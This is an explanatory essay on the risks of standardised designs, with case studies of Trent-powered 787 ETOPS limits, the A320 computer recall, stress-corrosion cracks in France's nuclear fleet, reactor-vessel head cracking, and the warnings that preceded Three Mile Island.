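Rules called ETOPS require a twin-engine airliner crossing an ocean to stay within a set flying time of an airport, measured on one engine. The Boeing 787 had a limit of 330 minutes, according to Australian Aviation's *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns* (2018). Such a long limit makes sense only if the remaining engine is very unlikely to fail.

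In April 2018 the FAA cut the ETOPS limit, the maximum one-engine flying time to a diversion airport, to 140 minutes for 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. The engines powered about a quarter of all 787s, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). When one engine stops during a long flight, the pilots normally raise the other to its maximum continuous thrust. But Rolls-Royce had found that, at high thrust and certain temperatures and altitudes, the airflow made a row of compressor blades vibrate at their natural frequency, which could crack and break them. Airlines had already found cracked blades in many engines, which made a second failure even more likely, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018).

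The two engines could fail for different reasons. A bird might stop the first, and the extra load could then break the second. If that load raised the second engine's chance of failure from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, losing both would become a hundred times as likely.

Corrosion was also cracking the Trent 1000's turbine blades, and regulators found a cheaper way to reduce this danger. European regulators, and later the FAA (2018), required airlines to replace one of an aircraft's two affected engines once the blades in both had passed a set number of flights. This made the aircraft's engines less likely to fail together, although the remaining worn engine was no safer.

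Neither measure required regulators to ground the 787. The FAA put the cost of the flying-time limit at $85 per aircraft, but that figure covered only an hour's work to revise the flight manual. Airlines also had to reroute long flights or find other aircraft for them.

### The A320 computer recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent within seconds, but 15 people reported injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa. Investigators suspected one of the computers that control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data these computers need. In the worst case, the fault could move the control surfaces at the tail hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

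About 6,000 aircraft had the fault, more than half of the A320 family in service. European regulators issued an emergency order the same day. Airlines had to install a safe version of the computer before an aircraft's first flight on 30 November or ground it, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). The FAA followed during the US Thanksgiving weekend.

Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) reported that most aircraft needed only an earlier version of the software, while a smaller group needed new hardware. Some airlines cancelled flights, but British Airways, easyJet and Wizz Air finished their updates overnight with little disruption. Operations were returning to normal by 1 December, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025).

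| | Geared-turbofan disks | A320 computers |
|---|---|---|
| First recall | 1,200 engines | About 6,000 aircraft |
| Time from the failure to the recall | Seven months | 29 days |
| Remedy | Take the engine apart, inspect the disks and replace them if necessary | Usually reload earlier software |
| Time for one repair | 120–300 days | Often overnight |
| Length of disruption | Years | Mostly one weekend |

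Software is easier to replace because a copy costs almost nothing and airlines do not have to wait for a factory to make it. Airbus already had a version that airlines could reinstall. The MAX's fault was also in its software, but Boeing had no safe earlier version of MCAS to go back to. American regulators kept the aircraft on the ground for 20 months while Boeing designed a new version and they checked it.

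Fast updates can also spread a defect. In 1990, new software disabled much of AT&T's long-distance telephone network, and a faulty update to a widely used AI model could reach its users just as quickly. Airbus reduces the danger within each A320 by using two kinds of flight-control computer with different software, so that a mistake in one program should not disable all the computers.

### How quickly a large fleet reveals a fault

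Concentration can make a fault easier to find. Suppose a design fault causes one serious incident per million flights and each aircraft flies five times a day. A fleet of 6,000 makes 30,000 flights a day, so it should have an incident after about 33 days. A fleet of 600 would take about eleven months. If ten manufacturers each had 600 aircraft, each with its own design fault, it would take ten incidents to find all the faults instead of one.

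The larger fleet also makes more flights at risk while engineers look for the cause. Over the 29 days between the JetBlue incident and the recall, 6,000 aircraft would have 0.87 further incidents at this rate, compared with 0.087 for a fleet of 600. But ten fleets of 600 would also have 0.87 between them, so the larger fleet does better overall. This comparison assumes that the first incident is survivable and that every design is equally likely to have a fault. It leaves out the disruption of the recall, which would ground one small fleet at a time but the whole large fleet at once.

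A larger fleet does less to expose faults that take years to develop. Pratt stopped producing the suspect powder in September 2021, but the compressor rotor did not break until 15 months later. Having more young engines in service would not have revealed the problem much sooner, because cracks need many flights to grow, and it would have put more bad parts into use. The best early warning came from older V2500 engines, which had disks made from the same kind of powder, almost three years before the A320neo's engine failed. Sharing a material across several engines spread the defect, but it also made that warning possible.

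### Engine choice and the shortage of spares

Airlines ordering an A320neo can choose between Pratt's engine and CFM's LEAP. Pratt's engine powers 46% of the roughly 4,400 A320neos delivered by early 2026, according to The Air Current (2026). If Pratt had been the only supplier, the defect could have reached more than twice as many of them. FlightGlobal's *Storage rates of GTF-powered jets in double-digits, analysis shows* found that airlines were storing far more of their Pratt-powered A320neos than of their LEAP-powered ones.

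The LEAP has also had problems, especially with turbine blades in hot and dusty places, but they were different from Pratt's and grounded fewer aircraft. Having two engines to choose from therefore limited the damage, even though both had defects. It was little help to airlines that had already chosen Pratt, because the two engines are not interchangeable on a finished aircraft.

A comparable defect in the LEAP could do more harm. By the end of 2024 manufacturers had delivered about 7,000 LEAP engines, compared with 5,000 geared turbofans. Versions of the LEAP power every 737 MAX, China's C919 and the A320neos that don't use Pratt's geared turbofan. An airline choosing among these jets could avoid the LEAP only by buying A320neos with Pratt's engine.

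Pratt also had to divide scarce parts between airlines waiting for repairs and Airbus, which needed engines for new aircraft. At least 72 airlines were flying A320neos with Pratt's engines. Pratt gave priority to returning grounded aircraft to service, and by spring 2026 it still had no agreement with Airbus on that year's supply. Airbus delivered only 114 aircraft in the first quarter and put off its target of 75 A320-family jets a month until late 2027, Leeham News (2026) reported, so airlines short of flyable jets also had to wait longer for new ones.

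More repair firms would help, but engine makers control much of the technical information, tooling and parts that independent workshops need. An agreement between CFM and IATA recognises airlines' right to use approved parts and repairs from other companies, and Emerton recommends that other manufacturers follow it. Independent workshops could have shortened the queue for inspections, but they would still have needed a supply of good disks to replace the faulty ones.

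### When regulators can afford a grounding

Regulators quickly ordered a fix for the A320, a more common aircraft than the MAX. But they let the aircraft keep flying for about a day before the deadline, and they knew most airlines could install the fix almost immediately. The order is therefore weak evidence that regulators would ground 6,000 airliners for months.

The powder recall was also easier for the FAA than its worldwide scale suggests. The agency's urgent order of August 2023 affected only 20 engines on American-registered aircraft. The risk to each disk depended on its age and material, so Pratt could stagger the other inspections, and airlines did not have to ground every aircraft with a geared turbofan at once.

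Aviation regulators have not yet had to decide whether to ground half the world's A320s when no quick repair was available. France's nuclear regulator came closer to facing such a decision when cracks appeared in reactors that shared a design.

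## One design for a whole country: France's nuclear reactors

France usually gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, a larger share than any other country. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), managed their construction and runs them all, and one company, Framatome, supplied them.

The designs are nearly as concentrated. According to Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, France had built 58 pressurised water reactors by 2000, and they supplied close to 80% of its electricity. These reactors use water under high pressure to carry heat away from the core. EDF still runs 56 of the 58: 32 that produce about 900 megawatts (MW) each, 20 that produce 1,300 MW and four that produce 1,450 MW. France built "the same three plants over and over", as Invention & Technology put it. EDF also has one newer and larger reactor at Flamanville, which it was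 still bringing up to full power in 2025.

### What repetition was meant to save

A utility with many identical reactors can pay once for a design, a training course or a set of manuals and use it everywhere. DiBella (1993) adds in *Advantages and Disadvantages of the French Nuclear Power System* that EDF's managers rotated between plants and headquarters, which spread know-how. EDF brought 53 reactors into service between 1975 and 1990.

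Standardisation also lets the regulator examine each design more thoroughly. EDF must review the safety of every reactor every ten years, but it does the common part of the work once for each reactor size. ASNR, the French nuclear regulator (known until 2025 as ASN), reports in *1300 MWe Nuclear Reactors* that almost 160 engineers and researchers spent more than 180,000 hours over five years assessing EDF's studies for the latest review of the 1,300 MW reactors. That is about 9,000 hours for each of the 20 reactors. Giving 20 different designs the same scrutiny would have taken 3.6 million hours.

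The third expected benefit was that one repair could serve the whole fleet. On Saturday 22 June 1991, a worker at the Belleville plant noticed water on the floor, and staff traced it to a bad weld on an emergency cooling system. They immediately told the other seven sites with 1,300 MW reactors. EDF and Framatome began discussing the problem on Monday and chose a temporary repair on Tuesday. Inspectors then found the same fault at 13 of the other 17 reactors of that size, and repair crews travelled from plant to plant.

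EDF's system doesn't always work this well. DiBella also describes faulty fire detectors in the 1,300 MW reactors, which kept causing trouble after a working group had devised a common remedy. He thought local staff could lose interest in problems that headquarters had taken over, and that a utility with so much experience of its own might give too little attention to that of other countries.

### What the cost and performance figures show

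French construction costs kept rising, though standardisation seems to have slowed the increase. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, compared French and American reactor costs in 2010 euros, excluding interest. French costs rose from €920 per kilowatt of capacity for two reactors finished in 1980 to €2,200 for two finished in 2000. American costs rose from about €600 for a reactor finished in 1972 to €8,500 for one finished in 1989.

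The two economists found that builders saved money by repeating a design only if the same firm managed the construction each time. They put the saving on the second reactor at 12.4%, but their estimate is an elasticity of 0.124, which implies that doubling a firm's experience with a design cuts costs by 1 − 2^(−0.124), or about 8%. They also used a Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure the variety of models under construction in a country. By their figures, a country building one model would take about 25% less time to build each reactor than one building two models in equal numbers.

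The comparison covers only two countries, which also differed in regulation, ownership and their response to the Three Mile Island accident. Later French reactors were bigger and had more safety features, so their higher costs do not show that repetition failed to lower costs. But an earlier analysis by Arnulf Grubler concluded that French reactors became more expensive as builders gained experience.

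Evidence also suggested that standardised reactors ran better. Lester (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power*, found that American reactors suffered "a sizable operating performance penalty" because utilities had bought several types and seldom had many reactors on one site. That advantage has not lasted. American reactors have produced around 90% of their maximum output since the early 2000s. In 2021, before the cracks described below had much effect on output, EDF's reactors were available only 73% of the time, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*.

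These all measure cost and output, not danger. No French pressurised water reactor has had a core damage accident, but the fleet has not run for nearly long enough to show that the risk is as low as regulators want.

### When to settle on one design

A country learns to build and run a reactor well by building the same one repeatedly, but it learns which kind is best by building several. If it standardises too early, it may build dozens of copies of a poor design. David and Rothwell (1996) analysed this trade-off in *Standardization, diversity and learning*.

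Trying several designs can save money when a country builds many reactors. Suppose it wants 20 and can choose from four designs, each with an unknown cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120. If it picks one design at random, it should expect to pay 100 per reactor. If it first builds one of each and then 16 more of the cheapest, which will cost 88 on average, it should expect to pay (4 × 100 + 16 × 88)/20 = 90.4. But a country that wants only five reactors would pay 97.6 on average by experimenting, a saving of 2.4 per reactor, and it could easily save more by repeating one design.

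Experimenting also takes time, because the country must run the trial reactors before it knows which is best. Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, applied the idea to China, which was then buying reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian vendors. He argued that this variety could make sense as a first stage if China set out to learn from it and perhaps waited to see how the reactors performed before choosing a standard.

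France needed less experimentation because it could use other countries' experience. After trying gas-cooled reactors in the 1960s, it adopted a proven American design under licence from Westinghouse. The varied American industry had in effect run some of the experiments that made French standardisation a reasonable risk.

### The cracks at Civaux

In October 2021 inspectors found signs of cracking in pipes at Civaux 1, one of the four 1,450 MW reactors, during its ten-yearly inspection. They were using ultrasound to look for thermal fatigue, which is damage to metal from repeated heating and cooling. EDF cut out the affected pipe elbows, and laboratory tests showed that the cause was stress corrosion instead.

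Stress corrosion cracking occurs only when a susceptible alloy is under tension in water with the wrong temperature or chemistry. At Civaux, the cracks started on the inside of the pipes, near welds, and spread along the boundaries between the metal's grains.

Engineers had not expected stress corrosion in these pipes, which are made of low-carbon stainless steel. Welding can cause the carbon in ordinary stainless steel to draw chromium away from the grain boundaries, which leaves them vulnerable to corrosion. Low-carbon grades largely avoid this, and operators of pressurised water reactors also keep the oxygen content of the water very low. *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024) reports that French plants had seen stress corrosion in stainless steel pipes before, but only between isolation valves, where the water chemistry can differ.

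EDF might have found the cracks earlier. When it re-examined old ultrasound records from similar reactors, it found signals that inspectors had dismissed as spurious, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Their method detected thermal fatigue well but stress corrosion poorly. Reactors in a standardised fleet can therefore share gaps in inspection as well as in design. ASN later told EDF to improve its checks in places where nobody expects damage.

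### Why an emergency cooling pipe matters

The cracked pipes belong to two safety systems. The safety injection system pumps water containing boron into the reactor if it loses coolant. The water cools the core, and the boron helps stop the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. The residual heat removal system carries away the heat that the fuel keeps producing after the reactor shuts down.

Neither system is used much during normal operation, but the cracks were in sections directly connected to the main cooling circuit, before the first isolation valve. If a pipe broke there, operators could not stop the leak by closing a valve. The pipe might also be most likely to break when it was needed, because a sudden flow of cold water would put extra stress on the metal.

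EDF and the regulator, ASN, said that backup systems would still have cooled the core if one cracked pipe had failed. But the backup lines in a reactor can have the same layout and kinds of weld, and a shared defect makes duplication less valuable, as it does with an airliner's two engines. ASN therefore had EDF study what would happen if two lines in the same reactor broke at once.

Most of the cracks were shallow. The pipe walls are 20–25 mm thick, and on cautious assumptions a crack becomes dangerous when it is about 5–7 mm deep. By February 2024 EDF had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks deeper than 2 mm. The worst, at Penly 1, was 23 mm deep in a wall 27 mm thick and extended a quarter of the way around the pipe.

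### Layout and weld repairs

EDF found that vulnerability depended mainly on the reactor's series. The 1,300 MW reactors come in two versions, P4 and P'4, and EDF calls the 1,450 MW reactors N4.

| Series | Reactors | Started up | Total capacity (GW) | EDF's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW | 32 | 1978–87 | 28.8 | Little or no vulnerability |
| P4 (1,300 MW) | 8 | 1984–86 | 10.4 | Little or no vulnerability |
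| P'4 (1,300 MW) | 12 | 1986–93 | 15.6 | Vulnerable or highly vulnerable |
| N4 (1,450 MW) | 4 | 1996–99 | 5.8 | Vulnerable or highly vulnerable |

Hot water from the main circuit swirls a short way into each side pipe, where the water is otherwise cooler and almost still. In some layouts the hot water settles above the cooler water, so the top of the pipe expands more than the bottom, which strains the welds. The P'4 and N4 layouts promote this layering, while those of the older series mostly do not. Two veterans of the French industry told Nuclear Engineering International that designers had been instructed to make the pipes more compact to reduce construction costs.

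Layout does not explain the deepest cracks. The Penly crack was in a straight section of pipe where the water did not form layers, at a weld that workers had repaired twice during construction. An ordinary weld leaves the metal partway through the wall under compression, which tends to stop a crack at about a quarter of the wall's thickness. A repair can remove that compression. EDF searched its construction records, found 320 repaired welds in the two systems, and considered 69 of them especially vulnerable. But many repaired welds had no cracks, and Simon, who directed ASN's work on pressure vessels, said that several factors had probably combined.

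The differences between series limited the damage. The 16 vulnerable reactors made up about 35% of the fleet's capacity. The share would have been nearly half if the 900 MW reactors had used the faulty layout instead, and if all 56 reactors had used it, EDF would have had no unaffected series to rely on.

However, the same differences also helped cause the problem. EDF would probably have had far fewer cracks if it had kept the older pipe layout, so changing a proven design can be risky, as can copying one. The P4 and P'4 reactors are otherwise similar, so even a little variety may be enough to contain a fault.

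### Which reactors EDF stopped

EDF announced on 15 December 2021 that it would keep Civaux 1 shut and stop Civaux 2. Within three days it had also stopped the other two N4 reactors, at Chooz, because they had the same design. Tests then found stress corrosion at Penly 1, a P'4 reactor already shut for its ten-yearly inspection, so EDF knew the problem was not limited to one series.

EDF searched the old ultrasound records for suspicious signals and extended its checks to seven more reactors, including 900 MW and P4 reactors, which proved much less vulnerable. Checking some reactors from every series reduced output, but EDF learned that pipe layout mattered and could avoid treating all 56 reactors as equally suspect.

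By July 2022 EDF had a plan for inspecting the whole fleet, and ASN approved it. A new ultrasound technique could measure the depth of a crack, so EDF no longer had to cut out a pipe to assess the damage. In the P'4 reactors, EDF chose to replace the vulnerable pipe sections whether or not it had found cracks in them.

### The fall in output

EDF's reactors produced 279 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2022, their lowest output since 1992 and down from 360.7 TWh in 2021. At one point only 25 of the 56 reactors were running.

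The French grid company RTE estimated that stress corrosion took an average of 10.2 gigawatts (GW) out of service in 2022. Planned maintenance took out slightly more, but it happens every year. At the rate at which EDF used its available capacity in 2022, the 10.2 GW lost to stress corrosion would have produced about 80 TWh, almost exactly the fall in output.

The shortage was very expensive because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up European energy prices. Buying electricity to replace what it could not produce cost EDF an estimated €29 billion, or about €355 for each missing megawatt-hour, and contributed to a record loss of €17.9 billion. At €50 per megawatt-hour, a more normal price before the crisis, the same cracks would have cost about €4 billion.

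EDF finished replacing the most vulnerable pipes in 2024. By the end of that year, ASN reported, EDF had found 80 cracks deeper than 2 mm. EDF expected to have inspected about 55% of the potentially affected welds by the end of 2026. In its report for 2025, ASNR reported more than 80 significant cracks in total and considered the situation under control. It still wanted EDF to understand better how the cracks form, and it was due to rule during 2026 on EDF's plan for long-term monitoring of the pipes.

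### The reactor-vessel heads

Thirty years before Civaux, EDF managed a more widespread defect without stopping as much of its fleet at once. In September 1991, staff at Bugey 3 were testing the main cooling circuit, with the fuel removed, at 207 bar, well above its normal pressure of 155 bar. Water leaked at about a litre an hour from the reactor-vessel head, the heavy lid on top of the reactor, according to Laka Foundation's *Defects in Bugey and Fessenheim Power Plant Reactor Vessel Heads*.

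The control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction, enter through dozens of metal sleeves in the head. One of these sleeves had cracked. The cause was again stress corrosion, this time in Inconel 600, a nickel alloy that engineers had chosen partly because they expected it to resist corrosion.

Inspectors soon found similar cracks at Bugey 4 and Fessenheim 1. By the end of 1994 EDF had inspected 47 heads and found cracks in 32, according to an EDF paper in *IAEA Specialists' Meeting on Cracking in LWR RPV Head Penetrations*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published. Only 105 of 3,213 sleeves had cracked, but each head has so many sleeves that most of the fleet was affected.

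The cracks ran along the sleeves, so a sleeve would leak before it broke, which gave EDF time to respond. A crack running around a sleeve would be more dangerous, because pressure could eventually blow the sleeve and its control rod out of the reactor. EDF installed leak detectors on heads that it had not yet inspected or that had deep cracks, repaired the worst sleeves and tracked crack growth in some of the others.

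It then decided to replace the heads rather than keep repairing them, and ordered 29 new ones from Framatome with sleeves made of Inconel 690, which contains about twice as much chromium. Replacing a head took about two weeks and fitted into a normal maintenance shutdown. The problem badly disrupted output in 1991 and 1992, but by 1993 it reduced the fleet's availability by only 0.2%. IRSN (2020), the regulator's technical adviser at the time, reported that nobody had found stress corrosion in the new alloys in service anywhere in the world.

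### Ordering a shutdown when the country needs the power

DiBella warned in 1993 that having to fix many reactors at once might force France to choose between nuclear safety and its electricity supply. A power shortage can also endanger people, for example by cutting off heating or medical equipment. A regulator considering a shutdown therefore has to weigh a small chance of a nuclear accident against a much larger chance of a less severe harm.

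ASN called in 2013, and again after the 2022 shutdowns, for France to have enough spare capacity to avoid this choice. Spare capacity is expensive, however, and covering the average loss from stress corrosion would have required about 10 GW of other power stations, or reliable imports, that France would not need in most years. Estimates of what standardisation saves in construction leave out this cost.

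If a defect is not urgent, EDF can instead stagger its inspections. When it had to check reactors for flawed steel in 2016–17, it stopped 18 of them in turn for about a month each, according to *Nuclear Power reduced to 50 %*, published by the pro-nuclear association Sauvons le Climat. Staggering is harder to justify when a crack could already be deep enough to break a pipe.

The events of 2021 and 2022 are fairly good evidence that safety can prevail in such a conflict. Reactors stayed shut during Europe's worst energy crisis in decades, at enormous cost to EDF, their state-owned operator. France avoided power cuts, helped by imports and lower demand. But the regulator, ASN, never had to impose a mass shutdown on an unwilling operator, because EDF stopped the N4 reactors itself and ASN praised its response.

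The decisions became more finely balanced after EDF found the deep crack at Penly in early 2023. EDF proposed checking the most vulnerable repaired welds sooner, and ASN agreed in April. ASN let Nogent 1 and Cruas 2 run until September, although each had suspect repaired welds on two auxiliary lines. In return, it required EDF to avoid operations that would strain those welds and to be ready to detect leaks quickly.

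This may have been a sensible judgement, since ASN had first demanded further tests and an analysis of a double break. The shortage of power may also have influenced it, but the published reasons are technical and don't show that ASN would have decided differently if France had had reactors to spare. ASN kept checking EDF's work closely, and says it had carried out more than 65 inspections related to stress corrosion by the end of 2023.

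### The more varied American fleet

American utilities bought reactors from several vendors and hired different firms to design the plants around them, so a design fault is likely to affect a smaller share of the fleet than in France. The United States also depends less on nuclear power, which supplies slightly under a fifth of its electricity. If a fault stopped 35% of nuclear capacity, France would lose about a quarter of its normal electricity supply and the United States about 7%. Much of France's vulnerability comes from relying so heavily on reactors, whatever their design.

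Variety in reactor designs can slow the response to a defect, as the vessel-head cracks illustrate. NRC's *Overview of Reactor Pressure Boundary Integrity Issues* shows that the agency began studying the problem in 1991, soon after the leak at Bugey. But no American plant inspected its sleeves until spring 1994. By the end of that year, EDF had inspected 47 heads, while American operators had inspected only a handful.

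The NRC had decided in 1993, for much the same reasons as EDF, that the cracks were not an immediate danger, because they would probably run lengthwise and leak before anything broke. Each vendor developed its own model of which plants were most at risk. In February 2001 inspectors at Oconee 3 in South Carolina found leaking sleeves, and repairs revealed that two had cracks running nearly halfway around them. A year later workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through the steel of the vessel head, down to its thin stainless-steel lining.

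The NRC ordered regular inspections at every pressurised water reactor only after these discoveries. The first American plant to fit a new head made with the better alloy did so after an inspection in the autumn of 2002, at least seven years after EDF had ordered its 29 heads.

American regulators and operators knew about Bugey from the start, so ignorance did not cause the delay. EDF could make one decision for the whole fleet and order many similar heads together. In the United States, separate companies had to decide whether a French problem applied to their own plants, and early inspections gave them little reason to hurry. They might also have moved faster if the NRC had ordered inspections in the 1990s, so variety was probably only part of the reason for the delay.

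The United States had several vendors with quite different reactor designs, but this did not protect it from the defect, because they had all used the same alloy, Inconel 600. Variety helps only if the reactors differ in the part that fails. French engineers limited the stress-corrosion problem by changing the layout of a few pipes between series. Reactors from different vendors may also have parts from the same forge.

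## Few reactor vendors and few forges

Utilities that want to avoid relying on one reactor design have fewer Western vendors to buy from than they did in the 1970s.

| Vendor in the mid-1970s | Country | What became of its reactor business |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | United States | Went bankrupt in 2017 and changed owners, but still sells reactors |
| General Electric | United States | Joined Hitachi's in 2007 and still sells reactors |
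| Combustion Engineering | United States | Went to the Swiss–Swedish group ABB in 1990, then to Westinghouse in 2000 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | United States | Sold no more power reactors after 1979; Framatome took over its servicing work |
| ASEA-Atom | Sweden | Became part of ABB in 1988, then of Westinghouse in 2000 |
| Kraftwerk Union | West Germany | Merged with Framatome's in 2001 |
| Framatome | France | Still sells reactors, now as a subsidiary of EDF |
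| Atomic Energy of Canada | Canada | Went to a private engineering company in 2011, which still sells reactors |

Half of the eight vendors have gone. The world total has fallen much less, because South Korean and Chinese companies have joined Russia's Rosatom as exporters. But many Western governments would not allow a Russian or Chinese reactor. The newcomers also added limited variety, because South Korea's main design descends from one of Combustion Engineering's, and China's Hualong One descends partly from French reactors that were derived from Westinghouse designs.

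The decline came mainly from a lack of customers. American orders dried up about five years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, so the accident did not start the slump.

### How one type of reactor took over

Nearly all these vendors sell light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. Britain and France spent 15 years promoting gas-cooled graphite reactors, but sold the last one in 1967, to Spain. By the end of 1975, the only serious competitor left was Canada's heavy-water design, according to Atomic Insights.

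The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light water owed this success largely to factors outside the technology. The US Navy chose it for submarines, which need a compact reactor. American companies adapted that work for power stations, the government subsidised them at home and abroad, and General Electric and Westinghouse sold early plants at a loss to win the market. Each sale gave them experience that made the next reactor cheaper and less risky.

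A worse design can stay ahead in this way. Suppose costs fall by 8% each time experience doubles, as Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimate implies. A design whose first reactor costs 100 will cost about 72 by the sixteenth (100 × 0.92⁴). A rival that starts at 90 is the better design, but utilities would have to build about seven of them before one cost as little as 72, and no single utility wants to pay for the first six.

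It is harder to say whether light water was the worse design, because no other type gained as much experience. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors ran very late and over budget, which gives little reason to think that the world would have saved money by choosing them.

### Why so few forges can make the largest parts

A large reactor vessel is a steel container more than ten metres tall, with walls over 20 cm thick. Vendors prefer to build it from a few huge pieces because cracks can start at welds, and inspectors must check every weld. For the biggest reactors, this takes a 14,000–15,000 tonne press and hot ingots of 500–600 tonnes, according to World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*. In 2009 only Japan Steel Works could make four of the parts for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. The company claimed nearly 80% of the world market for large nuclear forgings, a share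 that by itself implies an HHI of about 6,400.

Atomic Insights' *Reactor Vessel Forging Constraint Rapidly Disappearing* attributes the shortage of suppliers to low demand rather than technical difficulty. Japan Steel Works added a second 14,000-tonne press in 2010 and could then make twelve vessels a year, according to World Nuclear News' *JSW optimistic over order book*. The world may start only ten reactors a year, so this one plant could supply nearly all of them, and any new press risks standing idle. Westinghouse was ready to invest in a 15,000-tonne press at Sheffield Forgemasters in Britain, but the project collapsed in 2010 when the government withdrew an £80 million loan, according to World Nuclear News' *New press for nuclear market*.

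Owning a big press is not enough, however. Two established forges made large parts with too much carbon in them, as described below.

### The warnings before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) reactor, lost the water supply that carried heat away from its main cooling circuit. The coolant expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the incident in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

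Operators judged how full the circuit was from the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. Water surged towards the opening, so the gauge showed a rising level while the reactor was losing coolant. The crew thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. It took them about 20 minutes to shut off the leak with a second valve. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the incident did no serious harm.

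The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that B&W and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other utilities what operators should do. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators at other plants could easily make the same mistake. The next month a senior B&W engineer, Bert Dunn, warned colleagues that had the reactor been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He wanted clearer instructions for operators. In April an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, sent B&W his own analysis of the misleading gauge. B&W took nine months to reply and still did not alert its customers.

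On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island 2 in Pennsylvania, another B&W reactor, running at nearly full power. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed. They saw the pressuriser filling and cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted over two hours, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactive iodine escaped. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the emergency flow. Dunn's instructions would probably have prevented the accident.

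Westinghouse had seen a similar incident five years earlier. In August 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Beznau in Switzerland, and the pressuriser gauge went off the top of its scale. The operator closed off the valve within two or three minutes. Westinghouse wrote a report and marked it proprietary. Lanning (1979), in *Additional Precursor Event*, told NRC colleagues that it "could have provided some insight". Westinghouse formally told the NRC about the incident on 10 April 1979, thirteen days after Three Mile Island, and the NRC sent the report to all American operators that September.

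Commercial secrecy may have kept B&W from learning about Beznau, but Denton (1980), in *Reference by Dr. Pigford to Westinghouse Warning*, wrote that the regulator did not receive the report because the plant had behaved as expected and no rule required Westinghouse to send it. Westinghouse had at least trained its customers' operators to recognise a stuck valve, although its simulators did not reproduce the rising water level.

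Even without its rival's report, B&W knew that relief valves could stick open. This had happened nine times at its own plants before Three Mile Island, and B&W had not told its customers. A single vendor would have had records of both Beznau and Davis-Besse, but B&W's conduct suggests that this might not have helped. When EDF warned seven other sites about a bad weld in 1991, it could act at once because it ran all of them, but a monopoly vendor selling to dozens of separate utilities could still have kept quiet. American utilities set up their own body to share such lessons before the end of 1979.

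### General Electric's small containment

A reactor's containment is the sealed structure meant to hold radioactive steam and gas after an accident. It is usually a large, strong building with enough room for all the steam, but General Electric used a smaller one for its boiling-water reactors. In the first version, the Mark I, a steel vessel shaped like a light bulb surrounds the reactor, and pipes connect it to a doughnut-shaped chamber half full of water. If a cooling pipe breaks, the steam bubbles through the water and condenses, so the pressure stays low.

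Stephen Hanauer, a safety adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, thought this was a bad trade. Hanauer (1972), in *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, listed several weaknesses:

- If steam arrives faster than the water can condense it, the pressure can exceed what the small containment can bear.
- Hydrogen from overheated fuel becomes more concentrated in a small space.
- One valve stuck open between the two chambers can let steam bypass the water. Inspectors had just found five such valves partly open at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, and the indicators had not shown it.
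- The equipment is so cramped that it is hard to inspect.

He also wrote that the agency had for years accepted General Electric's misreading of its own test results. He proposed that, after about two years, the commission stop approving such designs, including a Westinghouse version that used ice instead of water.

Joseph Hendrie, a senior colleague who later chaired the NRC, replied five days later. Hendrie (1972) found the idea attractive in some ways and admired the "brute simplicity" of ordinary containments. But he thought reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power", because it would call licensed plants into question and might make it impossible to license others under review. The agency kept approving the designs. The NRC later answered Hanauer's technical concerns in its *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments*, after members of Congress had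 taken them up.

The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 all had Mark I containments. The tsunami had cut off the power for cooling, and no containment could have prevented the meltdowns, but the containments affected how much radiation got out. The operators could not vent the rising pressure successfully. Hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings and exploded, wrecking three of them.

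Hanauer was right about the small volume, but he worried mainly about a broken pipe, not days without power. Operators fill a Mark I with nitrogen so that hydrogen cannot burn inside it, a precaution Hanauer described. It worked at Fukushima, where the explosions happened outside the containments. At Three Mile Island, a large ordinary containment had survived a hydrogen burn that raised the pressure inside by 28 pounds per square inch (about 1.9 bar). This comparison supports Hanauer's concern about small volume, though the Fukushima reactors went without cooling for much longer.

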